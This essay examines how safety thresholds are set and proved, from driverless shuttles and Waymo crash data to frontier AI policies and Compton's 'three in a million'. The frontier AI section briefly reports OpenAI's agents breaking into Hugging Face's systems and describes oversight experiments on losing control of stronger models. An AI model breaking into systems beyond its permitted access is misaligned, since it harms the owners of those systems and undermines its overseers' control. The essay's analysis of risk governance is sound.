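Engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1e-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

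They also tried to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability, but highly recommends such testing for software in its most demanding class.

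Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, which Zhao and colleagues use as their point of comparison. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. A car that is only 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show the difference, and about 43 deaths would occur over that distance.

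### What driverless mileage can now settle

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
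|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The last row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to 8.8, which is still 15% of 58. Waymo also had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have had 93.

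This is Waymo's own analysis, but the company published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and the crash data are public. The weakest step is probably the adjustment for injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police, which Waymo puts at 32% of the total. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The data therefore settle the comparison with average drivers in these cities for injuries, airbag deployments, and serious injuries and deaths combined, but not for deaths alone. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a car that has had no fatal crashes.

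Careful drivers, the standard in the UN and British rules, are harder to compare because their mileage is unknown. But to match Waymo's rate, they would need 95% fewer serious crashes than average, which seems unlikely.

The shuttle operator can't use Waymo's record as its own, because its vehicles and software are different and Waymo's cities get little snow. Even if the record did apply, 271 million miles at an assumed average of 15 mph is 18 million hours, well short of 30 million.

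### Conservative Bayesian methods

Before the first trip, the operator may have good reasons besides test results to expect a low death rate, such as a simple emergency brake that engineers have verified thoroughly. Bayesian methods combine such prior beliefs with test results, but they normally require a probability for every possible death rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that people who choose these probabilities for convenience add assumptions that can dominate the result when testing has produced few or no failures.

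Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε, and the method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. If no deaths occur, the least favourable case puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate just above α, where a bad service is hardest to detect. For very low rates, the hours needed to be c sure that the rate is below α are

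T = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/(α − ε).

Suppose the engineering goal is 1e-9 deaths per hour. An assessor who is 90% sure that the shuttles meet this goal needs 7.5 million hours without a death to become 95% sure that they meet the target, which takes 25 years instead of 100. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 52 million hours, or 173 years, and one who is already 95% sure needs none. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends heavily on the evidence for θ, the assessor's initial confidence that the shuttles meet the goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved to be safe, but learned pedestrian detectors have only a short history of this kind.

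A death greatly weakens this kind of argument. In one of the paper's examples, a carmaker with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles if one death occurs, whereas by the formula above, about 190 million would be enough with no deaths. The prior allows for the possibility that the car is almost perfect, and such a car would be very unlikely to cause a death.

Software updates also require more evidence. Suppose a carmaker has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to claim parity with human drivers, and then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the carmaker needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs another 170 million. An operator that retrains its detector every few months would have to show each time that the new version is no worse.

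### Near misses, simulation and independent safeguards

Another option is to count events that are more common than deaths. If there is one death per 1,000 misses or violations, the target allows 1e-4 of these events per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this takes 30,000 hours without an event, which the fleet drives in about five weeks.

This works only if the ratio of 1 in 1,000 is right. The operator would need to observe about 3,000 misses and violations without a death to confirm the ratio from its own records. At the allowed rate, that would take 30 million hours, as long as testing for deaths directly. The ratio therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as research on how likely a pedestrian is to die at each impact speed.

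The records must also be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs that record a failure without showing whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If a shuttle brakes and nobody is hurt, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked, and the answer depends on the model they use.

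Near misses are useful even without a reliable ratio. Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that many faults first appear as minor anomalies, which gives engineers a chance to fix them before anyone is hurt. But some faults cause an accident the first time they appear.

Simulation avoids the wait. Thirty million hours of service contain 300 million pedestrian encounters. If a computer needs one second for each, 1,000 computers could simulate them all in three and a half days. The results are reliable only if the simulated encounters include the dangerous ones, in the right proportions and with realistic behaviour. If the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs once in ten million hours and always kills someone, that situation alone will cause as many deaths as the target allows.

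Simulation is more convincing for specific questions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software handles known kinds of fatal crash, but not that it never causes new ones.

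The operator could also combine safeguards. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate radar brake misses one in 200. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 200,000 encounters, which meets the detector's limit of 5e-6. Testing them separately takes only about 3,000 encounters without a miss for the detector and 600 for the brake.

However, a pedestrian who is hard for one sensor to detect may also be hard for the other. If the radar misses 5% of the pedestrians that the detector misses, instead of 0.5%, the combined miss rate is ten times the limit. Confirming the 0.5% figure would take about 600 detector misses, or 600,000 encounters, which is as many as testing the two sensors together would take. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to separately written versions of a program that check one another. They argued that experiments can't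 establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to justify assuming it.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Each of these methods could rest on a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the risk it calculates. If w is the chance that the argument is wrong, r the rate it supports and r′ the average rate if it is wrong, then

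overall rate = (1 − w)·r + w·r′.

Suppose the operator's evidence supports a rate of 1e-8 deaths per hour, a tenth of the target. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and the rate would then be 1e-4, that possibility alone adds 1e-7. The total of 1.1e-7 is above the target. A rate of 1e-4 is plausible because it would take a miss or violation in only 1% of encounters, and a systematic error in labelling the test recordings could hide that many failures.

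Because w and r′ are guesses, a critic could choose values that defeat any safety argument, but leaving out the second term means assuming that the argument can't be wrong. A better response is for the operator to limit the harm from a mistake. At 1e-4 deaths per hour, the fleet would kill about 30 people a year, so the error would soon be obvious. If the operator stops the service after the first death, a flawed argument leads to about one death instead of 30 a year. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw then adds 0.001 expected deaths in total, instead of 0.03 every year. Stopping after the first death helps much less with a smaller error, because at 1e-6 deaths per hour, ten times the target, the fleet would have a 74% chance of getting through its first year without a death.

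### NASA's thresholds and goals

NASA allows for risks that its analysis misses. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes two limits on the probability of losing a crew. The threshold is the most risk NASA will tolerate when a spacecraft first flies. The goal is stricter and applies in the long run. The tolerable risk moves from the threshold to the goal as engineers learn from flights, although NASA's rules don't specify how quickly. NASA also applies its own version of the ALARP principle.

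Both limits apply to the actual risk, but an analysis can add up only the risks from scenarios that somebody has thought of. In the 2003 Columbia accident, foam from the external tank punctured the wing, a risk that engineers had underestimated. A NASA review found that in the Space Shuttle's early flights, the risk from unknown and underestimated scenarios was at least three times the risk from those engineers had properly understood.

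Dezfuli and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a margin from the limit. If the shuttle operator assumed that missed risks were three times as large as known ones, its calculated rate would have to be at most 2.5e-8 deaths per hour, a quarter of the target. The margin shrinks as operating experience accumulates.

The factor of three comes from spacecraft, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit a town shuttle. The division of responsibility is easier to transfer. The company that builds the system has to show that the system meets the reduced limit, while the organisation above the company has to show that the margin is large enough. This division would give the shuttles' council or approval authority a reason to ask what the analysis might have left out.

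### Thresholds fitted to the data

An operator that can't prove its target may be tempted to replace it with one it can prove. Suppose the shuttles drive for a year with safety drivers on board and kill nobody. If the safety drivers never had to prevent a death, those 300,000 hours support a limit of 1e-5 deaths per hour. A safety case with α = 1e-5 would look complete, but it would allow three deaths a year, a hundred times the original target.

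A reviewer can look for several signs of this:

- The threshold is close to 3 divided by the number of test hours, or to the equivalent figure for another confidence level.
- Someone set or changed it after the results came in.
- The reasons for it concern sample size or test cost but not harm.
- It would have been stricter if the operator had been able to afford a longer test.

None of these proves the threshold is wrong, since a sound threshold can happen to match the size of the test. In that case, the operator should be able to give a reason for the threshold that would still hold if the test had been half as long.

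Analysts can also adjust the evidence to meet a fixed threshold. Youngblood and Dezfuli note that analysts sometimes reach a target only by relying on safety features that barely work, and that they tend to stop modelling once the answer looks good enough. When the US nuclear regulator asked power plant operators to examine their plants' vulnerabilities, it set no target for the risk of core damage. For most plants, the operators still reported values comfortably below the level they thought the regulator wanted. The plants may have been that safe, but a reviewer should ask which safety features each analysis relied on.

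Changing a threshold after seeing the results can be legitimate. Under NASA's system safety handbook (2014), the agency and its supplier can negotiate when a safety case falls short. They may agree to change the design, add controls, or relax the requirement that the system failed to meet, and they should document the result. Documentation lets others see the change, but the looser limit still needs its own argument that the extra risk is acceptable.

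### Provisional thresholds and staged deployment

A serious argument against waiting for proof is that more people could die in the meantime. The old buses killed 0.075 pedestrians a year, and the shuttles would kill 0.03 at the target rate. If the shuttles really are that safe, keeping the buses for the 100 years of a full test would kill about 4.5 more pedestrians. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice for automated cars and found that deploying them when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

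The operator could propose a provisional threshold that is openly looser than the target and applies only to a small service. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar approach by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". The first stage is small to limit the risk, and each period of safe operation supports a claim about a limited period ahead.

If the operator relied only on the absence of deaths, 300,000 hours without one would support a rate of 1e-5 deaths per hour. At that rate, the operator could run just one shuttle to keep expected deaths within 0.03 a year. As the record grew, the fleet could expand by only about 1% a year.

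Counting misses and violations makes the stages practical. Ten shuttles drive 30,000 hours in a year, which is enough to show that misses and violations are within the allowed 1e-4 per hour if none occur. Even if the service were ten times as dangerous as the target, the ten shuttles would cause 0.03 expected deaths in that year, the same as the full fleet at the target rate. The resident beside the busiest stop would also face no more risk than from the full fleet at that rate, because a tenth as many shuttles would pass by.

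A provisional threshold is defensible if the operator keeps the original target and fixes in advance the size of each stage, the evidence needed to expand and the events that would stop the service. The threshold should also have an expiry date, so that it doesn't become permanent because nobody revisits it. NASA's astronauts choose to fly knowing that early flights are riskier, but pedestrians don't get that choice, so the council should agree to the looser limit before the first stage begins.

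## Thresholds for frontier AI models

The shuttle operator can count pedestrian encounters and near misses, but developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, worry most about harms that have never happened, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. Most of their policies don't state the highest acceptable probability of such a harm. Instead, they set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards.

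A capability threshold serves a different purpose from α, the tolerated level of risk. Crossing a capability threshold means that the developer has to do more before going ahead, not that the risk is unacceptable. The tolerated level of risk applies later, when someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### The wording of three company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of both companies' policies with version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. The table paraphrases the main thresholds.

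| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. Critical: attacks well-defended systems without human help | Enough help with major attacks to add "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training, or a substitute for scarce top experts | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a very dangerous new one | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale |
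| Automated AI research | Replaces all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. None of the thresholds in the table includes a probability of harm. Their only numbers concern the pace and cost of AI research.

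In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was rewriting its framework as a result, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### The words that take the place of α

Under Anthropic's policy, a developer whose model passes the first threshold for weapons should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The word "significantly" serves as α here. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year and the model raises it to 2 in 10,000. Readers could disagree about whether this is significant, because the risk has doubled but has risen by only 1 in 10,000, and the policy doesn't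 settle the question. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

This standard is also a recommendation to the whole industry, not a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't implement them in time. Anthropic now says that it expects to meet the standard for the first weapons threshold but can't commit to following all its industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

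OpenAI similarly requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what this means in practice. Under the framework, a harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition sets a level of severity but not an acceptable probability of such harm.

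The published assessments of individual models use words too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "very low", and the card for Opus 5.5, from September, rates it as "low". The policy's rules for risk assessments don't tie either rating to a probability, so a reader can guess that the risk went up but can't tell by how much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%.

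In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) describes its new Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". The policy requires each report to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it does not require probabilities.

Vague wording also makes it hard to tell when a threshold has moved. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that, read literally, this described many existing models, but argued that such a reading missed the risks the policy was about. A month later, Anthropic changed the threshold to cover models that can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

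The new wording is clearer, and the old wording probably covered models that added little danger. But an operator who raised α after a failed test could give the same explanation. If Anthropic had stated how much added risk the threshold was meant to represent, outsiders could check whether the new wording allows more risk.

### What developers gain and lose by using capabilities

A developer can test a capability before release, without knowing how many people want to misuse the model or how well their victims defend themselves, and can act on the result before anyone is hurt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. One reason was that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging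 Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to make this decision.

Without a common measure of harm, companies can respond differently to similar capabilities. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but this policy didn't require any.

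Capability thresholds also can't be added up. The shuttle operator can divide its target between the detector and the planner because both shares are measured in deaths per hour. If five developers each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, each may call its own share insignificant, although together they add 1 in 2,000. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. It also requires the company's board and an independent trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on the dangers other developers already pose.

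Judging whether a safeguard justifies the resources it uses is also harder. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power. An ALARP test requires at least a rough estimate of the harm a measure prevents. Without that estimate, OpenAI can't show whether the monitoring is excessive or far too little.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest for defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of the twelve combined the severity of a harm with a probability, and none described a process for choosing its tolerance.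 No company gave a measurable standard for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

These grades measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behave. The criteria come from a framework developed by the graders' own organisation, SaferAI, which also builds quantitative risk models, so a company that rejects quantitative risk modelling will score badly. The Anthropic policy they graded predates the 2026 rewrite. But these objections don't affect the finding that no company stated a tolerated probability, which anyone can check against the documents.

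### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a threshold. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set and explain criteria for accepting systemic risks, and must not go ahead if the risks are unacceptable. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers with a safety margin.

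However, the Code defines these tiers by model capabilities. Developers may add risk estimates but don't have to, and the estimates they make elsewhere under the Code can be in words. A company can therefore comply without stating a probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure, with a section on accepting systemic risk and tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

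California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set a severity threshold for catastrophic risk. In Anterola and colleagues' summary, a catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. California's law counts these harms within a single incident and covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, but it doesn't specify how probable a material risk is. Its definition therefore doesn't distinguish a developer that tolerates a 1% chance per year of killing 50 people (0.5 expected deaths a year) from one that tolerates a one-in-a-million chance (0.00005).

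Britain's HSE shows how a regulator could fill this gap. Its limit for industrial sites, once in 5,000 years, also concerns accidents that kill 50 or more people. The figure isn't a ready-made limit for AI, but it shows that a regulator can set a frequency limit even when accidents are too rare to verify their frequency by counting.

Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, a company can be fined up to a million dollars for each violation of its own framework. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law may give companies a reason not to state a numerical threshold. Anthropic states in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning instead of any statutory definition, and that separate documents deal with legal requirements.

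### Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerated risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first define how much risk is too much, then use this to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should ultimately define the tolerated risk.

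The method is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people by at most 1 in 10,000. If would-be attackers make an average of 0.1 serious attempts a year, the model may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most

0.0001/0.1 = 0.001.

The developer then looks for the level of ability at which a model would give attackers that much help and sets the capability threshold somewhat below it.

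Nobody knows the number of attempts. If there is one every 100 years, the model could be allowed to raise the chance of success by 1 percentage point, but if there is one a year, by only 0.01 percentage points. The capability threshold could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Experts could still debate the number of attempts and the tolerated risk separately, and correct either without changing the other.

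### An expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues set out to apply this approach to real data. For each type of cyberattack, they calculate the expected yearly harm as

E[H] = N·P·h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm of a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with and without AI, summed over all types of attack.

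In one example, there are 80 million phishing attempts a year, and 10% succeed at a cost of 10,000 dollars each, for a total of 80 billion dollars. If AI raised the number of attempts by 10% and the success rate to 11%, the total would rise by 16.8 billion dollars to 96.8 billion.

One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. It divides this cost among ten types of attack and estimates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 67.9 billion dollars a year if anyone could use it through a public service. To keep the added harm below 1 billion dollars a year, access restrictions would have to cut the model's effective exposure to 1.5% of a public service's.

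The conclusion that public access would add more than a billion dollars of harm holds under more conservative assumptions. With the lowest estimate of the cost of cybercrime, the added harm is still about $13.6 billion. If better defences also cancelled out all the extra harm from low-skill attacks, which make up 73% of the total, about $3.7 billion would remain. But both figures assume an effect of AI on the remaining attacks that nobody has measured.

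The paper calls its inputs "author-calibrated priors" meant to illustrate the method, and warns against using them for release decisions without independent validation. The figures for the ten types of attack were chosen to add up to 500 billion, so they aren't independent evidence. The figures for how far restrictions reduce misuse have no source.

The comparison with a billion dollars has another weakness. Anterola and colleagues take that figure from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, but their own total covers a whole year and consists mostly of small frauds. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the billion only as a rough reference point. They give no argument of their own for the acceptable level of harm, and so justify it less carefully than they estimate the harm itself.

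The threshold they finally propose doesn't depend on the calculation either. A developer would need extra safeguards once its model completed the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed amount of computing. They chose this threshold because no model before 2026 had done this, and they write that it "would stand even if the expected-harm figures were revised". This makes the threshold easy to audit, but it marks a change in what models can do rather than the point at which harm becomes intolerable.

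The statistical rule also needs work, because a single lucky success can trigger it. The rule is meant to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, but the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. How strict the rule is therefore depends largely on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger it in 40% of tests with 10 attempts and in 99% of tests with 100. Requiring a minimum success rate, such as 5%, would avoid this, but someone would have to justify the rate chosen.

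### Where the evidence runs out

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but don't fill in any numbers. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these quantities but can't check their estimates against past attacks.

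Tests of models measure only parts of the problem. In trials at Anthropic, help from Claude Opus 4 raised experts' scores for written protocols by a factor of 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues point out that these are small trials without confidence intervals, so the true factor for Opus 4.5 could easily be above 2. Higher protocol scores also don't show how much more likely a real attack is to succeed.

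They therefore describe what a biological threshold should look like without proposing one that companies could use today. The threshold would apply when experts estimated a large enough increase in the overall chance of success, and only if the increase came from the practical stages that now stop most attackers. They argue that better information at the planning stage would not change the overall chance.

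Their own formula doesn't quite support that. It multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so doubling any one of them, including the chance of getting through planning, doubles the result. The practical stages matter more because their probabilities have more room to rise. A 50% chance of success can at most double, while a 1% chance could rise a hundredfold. A threshold based on expected harm should count increases at both the planning and practical stages.

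For automated AI research, the paper stops trying to estimate harm and looks for a threshold that all three companies have in effect already accepted. It proposes AI progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate would produce 12 more months of progress than the earlier rate would, the same gain as under Anthropic's threshold of twice the rate for a year.

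On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models improved at 43.6 points a year in the months up to Mythos Preview, compared with an earlier rate of 16.4 points a year. That is 2.7 times as fast, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the proposed threshold. The result depends on a baseline drawn between just two models. More importantly, a threshold that every company already accepts reflects what companies are willing to agree to, which may be quite different from what the public would tolerate.

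### Compton's three in a million

People who want AI companies to state a numerical risk threshold often cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who oversaw part of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Compton supposedly decided that the project should stop if the chance of this was more than three in a million.

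The earliest source for the number is *The Bomb – The End of the World?*, an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for a Sunday magazine in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly below the limit, so the work continued.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Buck was writing 17 years after the event, and she paraphrased Compton instead of quoting him. Compton gave no number when he told the story in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. He wrote that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, denied in 1976 that there had ever been a probability of three in a million and said that ignition was impossible.

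The 1946 technical report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller fits Bethe's account better. It finds that a reaction in the air would always lose more energy than it released, which is a safety margin rather than a probability. The report also recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The chance of an error in the argument may therefore well have been above three in a million.

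Even if the story is true, it doesn't give a reason for the number. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths, before counting future generations. It is also unclear whether the limit applied to one test or to every bomb anyone would ever explode. Some later accounts change the figure to one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

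Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, revived the story in 2025 when he called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI. He put it above 90%, based on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They had weaker AI models try to oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model was rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, the overseer succeeded 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the game.

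These games are weak evidence for a figure of 90%, because none of them, including the party game Mafia, resembles controlling a real system. The comparison with Compton also confuses the most risk he would accept, which was three in a million in Buck's story, with the Compton constant, which is an estimate of the risk itself. A company that calculated the constant would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

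### Whether a number is worth having

There are serious objections to using numbers to judge the risk of frontier AI. Most of the harms have no frequency data, and where past records exist, they may not apply because attackers adapt to safeguards. If an estimate multiplies three guesses that could each be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. A figure such as $67.9 billion looks more exact than any of the guesses behind it. A company could also use a low estimate to justify a release that a cautious person would have refused immediately.

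These are good objections to treating an estimate as a measurement, but they have much less force against stating a tolerated level of risk. The shuttle operator had to choose a threshold, 1e-7, without knowing the shuttle's true death rate, because the choice is about what people should accept. Feakins and colleagues describe setting an acceptable level of risk as an ordinary part of risk management in safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) organises its review around an established process in which an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any risks.

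Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems by whether they come from a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established risk management, or a failure to apply what people already agree on. The missing estimates are a scientific problem, but the missing risk tolerance is not, because no experiment could show how large a chance of a catastrophe is acceptable.

Describing a risk in words doesn't avoid false precision either. A company that calls a risk "very low" has made an estimate but hidden how uncertain it is. A range such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year" would be more honest and would make clear that the evidence can't show the risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

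The compromise by Koessler and colleagues therefore seems right, at least for cyberattacks, where some data exist on how often people attack and what it costs. Each developer would keep its capability thresholds as triggers but also state how much added harm per year they are meant to prevent, and regulators would set the upper limit. For biological weapons, a developer could still state the tolerated risk, but it should say openly that nobody can yet show whether a model meets it. Releasing such a model would still depend on judgement, but people outside the company could see how much risk it was prepared to take.

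## Recording the choice and reviewing it

The last step in choosing α is to write the threshold record, which need only be a page or two long. The shuttle operator needs it because engineers will still be retraining the detector and adding routes after the people who agreed on 1e-7 have left.

### What the record should contain

Defence rules already require several parts of such a record. *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), guidance from DE&S, which buys equipment for Britain's armed forces, tells project teams to put their numerical safety targets in the safety plan and to define their likelihood and severity bands, with units. The American standard *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) requires a hazard log that records each hazard's assessed risk, the safety measures and who accepted the remaining risk. An amended text, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is now current. By 2024 a working group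 had identified 62 gaps to discuss before any further revision, according to a briefing published by the NDIA, an American defence industry association.

UL 4600 (third edition; UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023) covers safety arguments for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that companies may choose how to make a vehicle safe but not how to describe its safety.

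The table lists ten items for the record and the closest requirement in the defence guidance or elsewhere.

| Item | Closest existing requirement |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | *MIL-STD-882E*: a severity category for each hazard |
| Exposure unit | DE&S: units for each likelihood band |
| Value | DE&S: numerical targets in the safety plan |
| Principle used | EU vehicle guidance: how the criterion follows from accident data |
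| Baseline data and their date | EU vehicle guidance: the data, with no explicit rule on their date |
| Alternatives rejected | DE&S: rejected safety measures, but not rejected thresholds |
| Who decided, and for whom | *MIL-STD-882E*: a named authority, with the users' agreement for larger risks |
| When, relative to the test results | A Norwegian standard: before the risk analysis |
| Division into budgets | DE&S: optional targets for subsystems |
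| What would reopen it | *MIL-STD-882E*: new hazards, or evidence that a known risk is higher or lower |

The DE&S defence guidance lets teams base a target on standards, the past performance of similar systems or engineering judgement. Its main gap is that it asks them to record the target but not which of these they used. It also warns that unmeasurable targets contribute nothing to safety. That warning is sensible for components, but a team that applied it to the whole shuttle service might choose whatever rate its tests could prove.

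Norway's NS 5814 requires companies to set acceptance criteria before they analyse the risk, according to Haugen and Rausand. A company could comply and still revise its criteria after a failed test, so the record should give the date of every version of the criteria and of the first test results.

The operator could attach the threshold record to the safety-case diagram, at the note that defines "acceptably safe". Hawkins describes a symbol for this kind of attachment, called an assurance claim point, which links part of a diagram to a separate argument for having confidence in it.

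### Who may accept the risk

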